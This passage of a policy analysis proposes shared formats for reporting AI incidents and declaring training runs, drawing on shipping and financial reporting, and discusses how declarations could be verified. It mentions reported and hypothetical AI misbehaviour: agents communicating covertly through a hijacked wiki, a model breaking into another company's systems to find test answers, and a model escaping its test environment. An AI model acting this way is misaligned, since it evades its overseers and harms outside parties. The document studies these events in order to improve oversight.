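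| Response | Options such as mitigation, with free text, optional | Actions in free text; whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment, yes or no | Nothing |
| Other authorities told | Nothing | Which authority, and under which law | Nothing |

The EU template may have started as a form for physical products. It has fields for a lot number and a firmware version, and one label refers to the "manufacturer". The field for the "date and time" of detection has a format that doesn't include a time.

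The OECD and EU lists of harms each have eight options, but the options do not match. "Death" and "harm to a person's health" on the EU list both become "physical" on the OECD list. Software cannot convert "physical" back using the type of harm alone, because it does not show whether anyone died. The OECD framework records death and injury in a separate field for the amount of harm, but that field is optional, so an authority that received reports in both formats could compare deaths only when the reporter had filled it in. The OECD's "reputational" harm has no EU equivalent except the catch-all for other reportable incidents.

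Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate EU template, which the Commission published in November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the template's fields follow the reporting commitment in the code of practice. The code calls for start and end dates, the resulting harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the response and a root cause analysis. Apart from the dates and the model's name, most of this has to be written as prose.

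Researchers have also proposed schemas. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) define a standard set of components for mandatory reports and recommend that voluntary reports and reports from the public draw on it too. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, uses two classification schemes, which Perset and colleagues describe. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has 70 criteria for harms and their circumstances. The other has 18, covering a system's goals, methods and causes of failure.

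### What software can check

A computer can check that a date exists and that the incident began before anyone detected it. It can also reject contradictory answers, such as a final report on an incident that is still open, which FIRE's rules exclude. A company's legal entity identifier has 20 characters, including check digits, and software can look it up in a register much as it would a ship's number.

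Models are harder to identify than companies. The EU template has a field for a system's number in an EU database, but an unreleased model may have only the name its developer gave it, and there may be dozens of versions. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights, would identify one version exactly. Further training would change the fingerprint, so an authority that wanted to follow a model over time would have to issue its own number.

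Software can confirm only that someone has filled in the cause field. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, an AI malfunction causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred in that form without it, so someone has to work out what would have happened without the malfunction. E2B's approach would suit AI incidents well. If a developer blamed a gap in its test environment and an outside evaluator blamed the model's training, the report could record both opinions and the evidence each used.

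Severity is also a matter of judgement, and the Financial Stability Board warns of bias in its own impact scales. FIRE partly avoids this problem for overall severity by defining the levels by the firm's response. An incident is "medium" if the firm has invoked its crisis management arrangements and "high" if the most senior crisis team has taken over. An inspector could check this from the firm's records, but a careless firm that never called its crisis team could give a serious incident a low rating.

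Three US states include deception in their definitions of a critical safety incident, but logs do not record a model's intent. Instead of a field for intent, the report could have fields for the developer to give the instructions the model received, the actions it took, whether it altered or deleted any records, and what it wrote in its visible reasoning. An investigator can compare each of these with the logs and then decide whether the behaviour amounted to deception.

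The second premise therefore holds for names, times and the status of an incident, and roughly for types of harm, but not for cause, severity or intent. A report can record those three only as someone's assessment, so an AI incident report would look more like a report of a drug side effect than a crew list.

### A stolen model

Suppose a company called Larkfield, which sells cloud computing in the EU, has trained a model called Heron but not released it. On 4 May 2027, Larkfield's security staff discover that someone has used an engineer's login to copy 180 of the 600 files that hold Heron's weights, and they close the account. The thief probably cannot run the model with only 30% of the weights, and nobody is injured.

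Larkfield's first report might contain these 15 fields:

| Field | Entry | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report stage | First report, version 1 | No earlier version exists |
| 2. Developer | Larkfield, with its legal entity identifier | The identifier is in the register |
| 3. Contact | Duty security officer, telephone and email | The format is valid |
| 4. Model | Heron, build 31 | Nothing, unless the authority has issued a number |
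| 5. Release status | Internal use only | The value is on the list |
| 6. Training computation | 3 × 10^26 operations | The entry is a number |
| 7. Type of event | Unauthorised copying of weights | The value is on the list |
| 8. Start | 2 May 2027, 23:10 UTC (estimate) | The start precedes detection |
| 9. Detection | 4 May 2027, 08:40 UTC | Detection precedes filing |
| 10. Means of discovery | Internal network monitoring | The value is on the list |
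| 11. Extent | 180 of 600 weight files | The first number does not exceed the second |
| 12. Death or injury | None known | The value is on the list |
| 13. Suspected malicious act | Yes | The value is yes, no or unknown |
| 14. Cause | Under investigation; stolen login suspected | The field is not empty |
| 15. Narrative | Someone copied weight files to an outside server using an engineer's login. We have closed the account. We do not know who has the files. | The field is not empty |

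The record would be the same for every authority, but Larkfield would not have to send it to all of them. California, New York and Illinois require a report of stolen weights only if death or bodily injury follows, so field 12 rules out a duty to report in all three.

As a cloud provider, Larkfield would probably have to report the theft under NIS2. ENISA explains that an event can count as significant if it could cause severe financial loss, even if it has not yet caused any. Under the EU's detailed rules for cloud providers, the theft of trade secrets also counts as significant, and unreleased weights are almost certainly trade secrets.

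It is less clear whether Larkfield must report under the AI Act. The code of practice lists the copying of model weights among the cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days. But the Act's own definition of a serious incident requires serious harm, and its research exemption might cover a model that Larkfield has not released.

The OECD framework would accept the theft as a hazard, because stolen weights could plausibly lead to harm later. However, Larkfield would have to choose "other" for the mandatory question about how the AI system relates to the incident. The options include direct cause, contributing factor and human error, but none covers a stolen system.

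A small change in the record could create a new reporting duty. If someone used the stolen files to injure a person, field 12 would change and the three state laws would apply. If the thief had also copied users' conversations, EU data protection law might require a report. Software could flag some of these duties, since California's rule on stolen weights depends largely on fields 7 and 12, but it could not flag duties under California's rule on deception, which depends on a judgement about catastrophic risk.

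A shared format therefore does not create a common duty to report. In Wei and Heim's framework, who must report, which incidents count and how an authority enforces the duty are separate design choices, and agreeing on a list of fields does not settle any of them. FIRE has a field in which the firm states, for each recipient, which rule triggered the report, but each authority writes its own rules. A firm that reports voluntarily can select "not triggered" in that field. Larkfield could do this to send California the record it had already prepared for Europe, with almost no extra work.

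### From the first call to the final report

No AI authority appears to have published a complete procedure for an incident like this, but the financial and cyber formats supply most of the stages. For Larkfield the procedure might run as follows:

1. The duty security officer telephones a line that the authority staffs day and night. The officer explains what has happened, whether the danger continues and how to call back, and receives a reference number. A telephone call is also safer than email if the thief may still have access to Larkfield's network.
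2. Within a day, Larkfield files a short first report under that number. FIRE requires 19 items for an incident that is still open, and most of them identify the message, the firm and its contacts. The Cyber Resilience Act platform requires eight fields for a severe incident, plus the countries where the product is available if the company knows them. Neither requires a cause at this stage.
3. The window checks the entries and issues a receipt that shows the time of filing and the offices that will get the report. Larkfield can use the receipt to prove that it met a deadline. Under NIS2, the authorities must also respond to the report itself.
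4. The window sends the report to each office that has a legal right to it. The EU's proposed single entry point would check the format of cyber reports and forward them in a similar way, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. FIRE also lets one authority forward a report to another, and the first authority should then tell the firm. Distribution should be narrow in a case like Larkfield's, because details of a weakness that is still open would help the next thief.
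5. As the investigation continues, Larkfield sends updates. On the Cyber Resilience Act platform, earlier answers carry over by default, so the company edits only what has changed. The window should keep every version so that investigators can see what the company knew at each point.
6. Larkfield files a final report with the cause, the lessons and a date for each corrective action. In FIRE, the number of required items rises to 48 by this stage.
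7. If the window fails, Larkfield uses a published alternative, such as a separate encrypted mailbox, and the time of that message counts for the deadline. The fields can stay the same. The European Commission's template for major IT incidents at financial firms is deliberately technology-neutral, so that it can fit into different reporting systems.

The EU's draft template for high-risk systems varies the sixth step: a company can conclude in its final report that the incident was not reportable after all, and give its reasons. This would help developers file early instead of waiting while their lawyers debate whether an event meets the definition, although they would still have to decide which doubtful events to file.

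FIRE's three statuses (open, resolved and closed) would not fit the theft well. A firm can mark an incident resolved once it has dealt with the immediate effects. Larkfield could do that as soon as it had closed the engineer's account, even though the thief would still have the files. An AI format needs another status for incidents in which someone else still has the weights.

Reporting in stages may require the same engineers to stop an attack and write about it at the same time. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, complains in *Digital omnibus* (2026) that the EU's varying deadlines make companies file premature updates when they should be fixing the problem. The association wants one template, a deadline of about 72 hours for substantive reports, and a clock that starts only when the company has confirmed the incident.

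A single template and deadline would save work without hiding anything from the authorities. But starting the clock later would be a mistake for AI incidents, since confirmation can take weeks and the authority may need to act sooner. A telephone call followed by a very short first report would address most of the industry's concern. The form has to stay short. Ropes & Gray warn that a new EU template for data breaches, which goes beyond the legal minimum, could become "closer to a regulatory questionnaire than a notification form".

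### Failures that no list anticipates

A fixed list of incident types can make a new kind of failure look like an old one. The takeover of the German wiki by OpenAI's agents would probably have fit best under FIRE's "compromise" type, which includes the hijacking of resources. An official who counted incidents by type would have seen one more hijacked website and missed that AI agents were communicating through it.

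The Hugging Face event would be similarly hard to classify. On the Cyber Resilience Act platform, a company states whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act, and "unknown" is for cases where it has not yet determined the cause. OpenAI could know every step its models took and still be unable to answer, because it is unclear whether a model that breaks into another company's systems to find test answers is malicious. In FIRE, OpenAI would have to decide whether the cause was a malicious act, a system failure or both.

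A required narrative is the main protection against poorly chosen codes. FIRE requires a description from the first report onwards, and the OECD framework also requires one. The developer's account of the 18,000 posts remains in the record even if the code chosen for the wiki is poor. The form should also include "other" in its lists and require an explanation from anyone who selects it.

The authority then has to revise the lists. If several "other" entries described agents passing messages through public websites, it could add a code for that. MedDRA's maintainers update the dictionary twice a year, while the Financial Stability Board plans its first review of FIRE two years after publication. Two years would be too long for AI, since the gap in SB 53's definition became apparent within seven months. An AI format would need at least two revisions a year, plus an emergency procedure like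 the one for ship data in the EU.

Frequent revision makes it harder to compare one year with the next. An apparent rise in one type of incident may only mean that a new code was added. FIRE includes the version of the format in every report, so analysts can at least see which list the firm used. If the authority has kept the narratives, it can also apply the new code to old cases.

The authority could also code incident types and causes itself. Editors at the AI Incident Database review each submission and then classify it. If an AI authority did the same, the developer would supply the times, names and narrative, and trained analysts would choose the codes. The analysts would probably code incidents more consistently than staff at several companies, and a developer could not make an incident look minor by choosing a mild category.

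This would be practical for frontier incidents because there are so few frontier developers that a small office could read everything they sent under the current laws. Drug regulators receive far too many reports to do that, so they use codes to decide which ones to read first. An AI authority would have the same problem if a broader law made every unauthorised contact with an outside system reportable, and its analysts would then need the coded fields to find the few serious cases.

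## Declaring training runs

Larkfield's report could identify Heron only by the company's own name for it, because no authority had issued the model a number. If developers had to declare large training runs in advance, an authority could issue a number then, and every later report about the model could reuse it.

A large training run also resembles a port call more than an incident does, because the developer plans it in advance and can describe most of it in numbers. Recital 112 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that developers can know before training ends whether a model will pass a threshold because they allocate computing resources in advance.

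Training computation is a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before the run begins, so it can be used for an early notice. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists other measures lawmakers could use to sort models, including benchmark scores, revenue and number of users, but a developer learns those only after training.

### What governments have required

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told the US Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were training very large models or planned to. The order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The department sent a mandatory survey in January 2024, and that September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal.

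Under the proposal, a company would have emailed the department every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The department would then have sent questions about the security of the training, who held the weights and how the model had performed in safety tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer. After notifying the department, a company with nothing more to declare would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row.

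Companies would also have had to declare any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

The department thought that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, compared with roughly three hours for a port call. The companies would presumably have spent most of their time answering the questions, since the notice itself was only an email.

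The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule.

State laws on frontier AI still use the figure of 10^26, as does a federal draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But these laws use it to determine which companies have duties, and none of the three state laws appears to require notice of a run. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough run, yet it doesn't have to tell the state about it. Illinois comes a little closer to requiring notice. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Illinois law names development as a trigger,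 although its main disclosures are still due at deployment.

The bills before Congress may not change this. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Trahan has since revised, covered any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or "initiated training" of one, according to her office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The larger developers it covered would have had to register, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains, but registering a company is different from declaring each training run.

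The SAFE AI Act might indirectly lead to declarations. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would let a federal AI centre require companies to keep within limits on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computation is an obvious input, and the centre could hardly enforce a limit on it without knowing how much each company was using.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will. If the provider does not, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk. The Commission must also keep a public list of these models, so outsiders can see which ones it knows about.

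The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers that the office expects providers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk.

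The AI Act's exclusion of research models may also remove this duty for a model that a company never intends to sell. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) refer to models trained "with a view to placing" them on the market. The guidelines narrow this gap by treating a model as on the market if internal processes essential to a company's products depend on it. A model used only to run experiments might still be exempt.

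Providers must send their notices through EU SEND, a secure platform for documents addressed to the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Serious incident reports under Article 55 go through EU SEND too. The AI Office therefore already receives both through the same platform, although there is no sign that facts from a training notice carry over into a later incident report.

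No US authority appears to require notice of training runs at present, so the argument's first premise, that several authorities want the same facts, does not hold for them. A joint platform would not save developers any filings. Its main benefit would be to give each model a number for use in incident reports.

### A 60-day run

Suppose a company, Penhallow, plans to train a model, Egret, with 5 × 10^11 parameters (weights) on 2 × 10^13 tokens (words and fragments of words).

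For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, so the total is about six per parameter per token:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

At 10^24 operations a day, the run takes 60 days. It reaches the EU's threshold at the end of day 10 and finishes well short of California's.

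The European Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed used. If Penhallow uses 29,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% of peak for 60 days, the estimate is again about 6 × 10^25 operations.

Estimates are permitted to be off by up to 30%, so the true value behind Penhallow's figure could be anywhere between 4.2 × 10^25 and 7.8 × 10^25. Egret is over the EU threshold of 10^25 across that whole range. But a developer that estimated 8 × 10^24 could be within the permitted error and still exceed the threshold, which is one reason the guidelines tell developers below it to keep monitoring their compute use.

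Penhallow approves the budget on 1 March 2027 and will start the run on 22 March. Under the guidelines, it should estimate the computation before the run begins, so its notice is due by 15 March, two weeks after the approval. If the two weeks ran only from the day Egret reached the threshold, 31 March, the notice would not be due until 14 April, more than a third of the way through the run.

People can easily dispute when a company "knows" it will pass a threshold. A law could avoid such disputes by requiring notice a fixed number of days before the planned start of the training run, much as Port Ellery requires declarations 48 hours before arrival.

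The notice might contain these fields:

| Field | Penhallow's entry | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Penhallow, with its legal entity identifier | Sale of the project |
| Model number | Issued by the authority on receipt | Nothing |
| Earlier models used | None | Adding another model's weights or private output |
| Planned dates | 22 March to 20 May 2027 | Faults and pauses |
| Parameters | 5 × 10^11 | A new design |
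| Training tokens | 2 × 10^13 | More or less data |
| Operations in this run | 6.0 × 10^25 | A change in either of the two entries above |
| Operations in all planned training | 7.0 × 10^25 | More training after the run |
| Method of estimate | Six operations per parameter per token | A switch to the hardware method |
| Sites | One data centre | Use of a second |
| Intended use | Release in the EU | A decision to keep the model internal |
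| Status | Planned | Start, completion or cancellation |

The EU notice should include the total number of operations, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer estimated it. Under the guidelines, the developer should supply details such as the number of parameters only if it contests the classification, for instance by arguing that its model is less capable than the computation suggests.

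Every entry in the table is a number, a date, a name or a choice from a short list, so training runs satisfy the second premise much better than incidents do. But as the last column shows, a developer may revise most of these entries before the model is finished, whereas a ship's tonnage rarely changes during a port call.

### When a model outgrows its run

A ship can be in only one port at a time, but a developer can split one training run between data centres, possibly in different countries. The guidelines have no specific rule for split runs, but the hardware formula in them can be used to add up the chips at all the sites. One notice is therefore enough if the developer files it and the field for sites can hold several entries.

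The American proposal's rule on clusters would have worked less well. It counted machines as one cluster only if their connection was faster than 300 gigabits a second. Two sites with a slower connection could each have stayed below the cluster limit while training the same model.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say when a run ends. After the first large run, known as pretraining, the developer sets the model tasks and trains it to repeat the approaches that succeed. Both the American proposal and the EU guidelines count this training. Suppose Penhallow plans to use 10^25 operations for it, but the results are so good that it uses 4.5 × 10^25. Egret's total rises to 1.05 × 10^26, and Penhallow becomes a frontier developer under California law without starting a new pretraining run.

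The rule of six also fails here, because the model writes many attempts at each task and writing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If Penhallow trains on only one attempt in ten, then for each token it keeps, it uses about 20 operations per parameter to write the attempts and six to train. The total of about 26 is more than four times what the rule gives.

The guidelines don't discuss discarded attempts in reinforcement learning, but these probably count, since the guidelines count every sample of private synthetic data generated, including those the developer throws away. They leave out the computation used to train a reward model, a separate model that scores the attempts.

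Egret can keep the same number throughout, but the notice needs a running total. Penhallow could update the notice whenever the total passes a legal threshold or differs from the last estimate by more than 30%.

The guidelines treat all further training by the original developer, including after release, as part of developing the same model, so a model number issued in 2027 could still apply in 2029 to a far more capable system. An incident report would therefore need to include the version as well as the model number.

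If another company modifies Egret, it normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. For a model trained with 1.05 × 10^26 operations, that is 3.5 × 10^25, several times the amount that would trigger a notice for a model trained from scratch. But if the second company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold drops to a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24. Whether the same modification creates a new provider could therefore depend on what the second company knew.

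Some important changes involve no training. If Penhallow gives Egret access to the internet, or lets a thousand copies work together, the total number of training operations stays the same, so no compute threshold would reveal the change.

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the parent. Suppose Penhallow trains a student with 5 × 10^10 parameters on 10^13 tokens generated by Egret. Training the student takes 3 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU threshold. The guidelines exclude the computation used to train Egret, but they count the computation used to generate the tokens, unless the resulting data are publicly accessible. Generating the tokens takes 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 10^25 operations, which brings the student's total to 1.3 × 10^25.

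Penhallow would therefore have to declare the student. If Penhallow published the text and another company trained an identical student on it, that company's total would be only 3 × 10^24, so it would not have to give notice. That second student would also have no number, even though its abilities came from a model the authority already knew about.

Merging is the hardest case for a system that gives each training run one identifier. A developer can average the weights of two models in an afternoon and get a third. The guidelines add together the training computation of the originals, so merging two models of 6 × 10^24 operations each produces one of 1.2 × 10^25. The merged model needs a notice even though neither original did and making it required no large training run.

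The sum is less clear if the originals share an ancestor. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 operations, makes two variants with another 5 × 10^23 each, and merges the variants. Counting the base twice gives 1.7 × 10^25, and counting it once gives 9 × 10^24, which is under the threshold. The guidelines don't cover this case. Counting the base once makes more sense, since the developer trained it only once.

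Shipping records ships and port calls separately, whereas a training-run declaration tends to combine the model and the run. The *Ansgar* keeps one number for life, and each of her port calls has its own record. An AI authority could likewise number models and runs separately, and require each model's record to list the runs and earlier models that went into it. Egret would have one model number and two runs, one for pretraining and one for reinforcement learning. The student's record would list its own run and Egret as its parent, if the law required developers to declare students below the threshold. A merged model would have two parents and no run. Its developer might decide to make it on the morning of its release, so a rule based on planned start dates would give the authority no warning.

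## Checking what is declared

If Penhallow entered 6 × 10^25 operations for a run that took twice as many, the authority's software would accept the figure because it is a number in the right format. The window at Port Ellery would likewise have accepted a crew list with a sailor missing. An authority needs another source of information to discover that a correctly formatted declaration is false. The argument's fourth premise is that the authority has such a source or can withhold something the reporter wants.

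The comparison with shipping is limited because ships are physical, though port authorities see less than one might assume. A container ship can't hide from the harbour it is entering, but an AI model is a file, and its escape from a test may leave no trace except in the developer's own logs.

### What keeps a ship's declaration honest

A ship's declared arrival can be checked against several other sources. International safety rules require cargo ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages to carry a transmitter that broadcasts their identity and position. At many ports, a pilot who knows the local waters comes aboard to guide the ship in, and the port assigns it a berth. If the *Ansgar*'s agent gave a false arrival time, the pilot's and the port's records would both contradict it.

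Officers can also board foreign ships that enter their country's ports and inspect them, which is called port State control. Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body* says these inspections cover safety, pollution and the crew's living and working conditions. Inspectors look more closely when they have clear grounds, such as a crew that does not know essential safety procedures, according to Maritime Cyprus' *Loss Prevention* (2025). They can detain a ship until its owner corrects serious faults.

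Neighbouring countries coordinate these inspections through regional agreements. For the Paris agreement, which covers Europe and the North Atlantic, Paris MoU (2026) gives the 2025 detention rate, and IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern* gives the number of inspections. For the Asia-Pacific agreement, Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* reports a record number of inspections, and LMITAC (2026) gives the number of detentions, citing a study by safety equipment suppliers. The U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) gives the American figures.

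| Region | Inspections in 2025 | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic (Paris) | 16,474 | 688 | 4.18% |
| Asia-Pacific (Tokyo) | 35,546 | 1,255 | About 3.5% |
| United States | 8,999 | About 76 | 0.85% |

The Asia-Pacific inspections covered 19,980 ships, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, so inspectors visited each ship nearly twice on average. In the Paris region, 60% of inspections found at least one fault. Inspectors pick out riskier ships, so these rates probably overstate the problems in the world fleet.

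Most of the faults that Port State control inspectors find have little to do with declarations. In the Paris MoU region, fire safety accounted for 16.8% of faults, and fire doors alone for 3.1%. These inspectors mainly check whether a ship is fit to sail, while immigration officers check the crew list and customs officers check the cargo. An AI authority would similarly need to decide whether its inspectors should check a company's safety or the truth of its reports.

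The people with a stake in a ship also need the port's cooperation. The crew want to go ashore, customers want their containers, and the owner loses money every day the ship lies idle. The port can hold up the crew, the cargo and the ship until the declarations arrive. In the worst cases, a country can refuse the ship entry altogether. Paris MoU members refused access to 19 ships in 2025, up from 15 the year before.

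### Sealed boxes and false positions

In 2020 the National Cargo Bureau, an American non-profit that inspects ships' cargo, reported that it had opened 500 containers and found at least one fault in 55% of them. Most of the faults were in how the goods were packed or secured, but about 6.5% of the containers held dangerous goods that the shipper had misdeclared. If the sample was random, the true share was probably between 4% and 9%.

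The shipper usually packs and seals the container. The shipping line passes the shipper's description to the authorities, and nobody in between has looked inside. If a shipper describes fireworks as toys, the window receives a valid commodity code for toys and forwards it to customs. Software can flag two entries that disagree, but it would miss a lie repeated consistently in every entry.

Even a ship's position can be false, because the tracking system relays whatever the ship transmits. In 2023 *The New York Times* reported that the tanker *Cathay Phoenix* had broadcast a position near Japan while satellite images placed it at a Russian oil terminal. Other ships don't appear on public tracking at all. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) compared tracking data with satellite images from 2017 to 2021 and concluded that public tracking missed 21% to 30% of transport and energy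 vessel activity. These figures don't measure how often ships deceive, because some ships were missed for innocent reasons, such as poor reception.

Forged papers are also a problem. In October 2025 the committee that runs the Tokyo agreement discussed a rise in ships with fraudulent flags, registrations or certificates, and agreed to consider measures against them. A forger can copy a genuine ship number, and the copy will pass the check-digit test.

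Physical facts are therefore easier to check only where someone independent is looking. A ship's false position report can go undetected in mid-ocean but not at a berth. Shippers misdescribe what is in their containers, even though the cargo is as physical as the ship. AI developers also have physical assets, including very large data centers. Premise 4 depends on which declared facts leave evidence that someone other than the developer can examine.

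### Evidence from outside an AI company

Suppose that on day 40 of Egret's training, Penhallow tests an unfinished version of the model. Egret gets out of the test environment and spends three hours in the company's internal network, then an hour on another firm's server, before an engineer stops it. Penhallow does not report the incident to any authority.

**Chip and electricity records.** Penhallow's declaration assumes that its 29,000 chips run at 40% of their peak speed. If the training run actually used twice the declared computation, Penhallow must have used more chips, taken more time, or run the chips at 80%, which would be remarkable for a large training run. An authority could look for extra chips in purchase records, cloud invoices or electricity bills. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 29,000 chips draw about 40 megawatts, and twice as many would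 draw about 80.

These records can expose an implausible declaration, but they can't confirm an honest one because the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. Penhallow could say that the additional electricity went to serving customers, and the authority would then need the company's own job records to check this.

The EU does not yet seem to check much of what AI developers declare. Uuk summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who complain that the most demanding duties on developers depend on self-declarations. They want the EU to become able to verify claims about compute use and test results.

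None of these records would reveal Egret's escape, because four hours of activity by one copy of a model makes no noticeable difference to a 40-megawatt electricity bill. Theft of the weights would not show up there either. Chip records can help verify training-run declarations, but they are nearly useless for detecting incidents.

**Reports by victims.** The owner of the other server might notice the intrusion, as Hugging Face did in July. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, list later cases involving an Australian Medicare site and US government agency websites. All three support whistleblowers and oppose self-policing, so they had reason to choose unflattering examples, but outsiders did discover several of these events before OpenAI told the public.

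A single window could use this by accepting reports from victims as well as developers and matching them by time and affected systems. If the server's owner reported an intrusion that was traced to Penhallow, and Penhallow had reported nothing, the authority would know to contact Penhallow. A port similarly compares the arrival time reported by a ship's agent with the one reported by the pilot.

But the victim would know only about the final hour. The three hours in Penhallow's own network would stay hidden, and so would any near miss where the model never reached another company. Larkfield's stolen weights would have no outside victim until somebody used them.

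**Staff who speak up.** The engineer who stopped Egret knows what happened and may also know why Penhallow chose not to report it, which no outside record could show. SB 53 protects employees who handle the gravest risks from retaliation for reporting certain dangers or violations to the authorities. OpenAI tells its staff that they have the right to report to government agencies, and since April 2024 it has run an internal line for raising concerns anonymously.

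Staff may still be unsure what they can safely say. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the July incident. One of those two was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. They deny that their dealings with outsiders went beyond their jobs. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the handling of their dismissal has made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

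They are parties to the dispute, and nobody has published a count of concerns raised before and after. But the effect they describe is plausible whichever side is right about the dismissals, because employees who can't tell which conversations with outsiders the company allows will probably have fewer of them. Staff reports are the most informative of these three sources but the least dependable, since an authority can't schedule them and may never learn that someone stayed silent.

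### Evaluators inside the companies

An inspector inside Penhallow would not have to wait for a leak. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting outside organisations work on their premises as embedded evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a team from METR. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may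 say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Under terms like these, an evaluator at Penhallow could read the incident log, interview the engineer and compare both with what the company had told the authorities. Anthropic also describes reporting incidents as part of the evaluator's job. But its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

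OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has its own subject, and their terms would affect what they could find out about an event like Egret's escape, and what they could publish:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own monitoring may have missed. OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, limits this first phase to that run. An escape during another run would fall outside it.
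- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One of the claims they will test is that models have not tried to subvert controls during internal use. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, they can say so.
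- Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its complete findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce would therefore find it hardest to tell the public about an unreleased model like Egret, though it could tell the committee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that access would be comparable to an employee's, but Transluce says its access is not. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

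Limits on what outside assessors can publish can matter as much as their access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. METR's resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its highest-level conclusions. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster.

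That study concerned the speed of research, where almost every useful number is commercially sensitive, and it began two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. Anthropic could also redact anything that wasn't public, which is much broader than the categories announced in October. An account of how a model escaped might need less redaction. A confidential report to an authority need not be redacted at all, and a reporting law could require evaluators to send the authority an unredacted copy.

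Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects this comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and is too close to the company, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

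Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published the terms. The lack of a veto answers part of the criticism, but the point about authority still stands. A port State control officer works for a government, and the shipowner can't choose the officer or end the inspection. But the officer is usually aboard for hours, while an embedded evaluator stays for weeks or months and can learn where a company keeps its records. METR's team may understand Anthropic much better than an inspector understands the *Ansgar* but have less power to act on what it learns.

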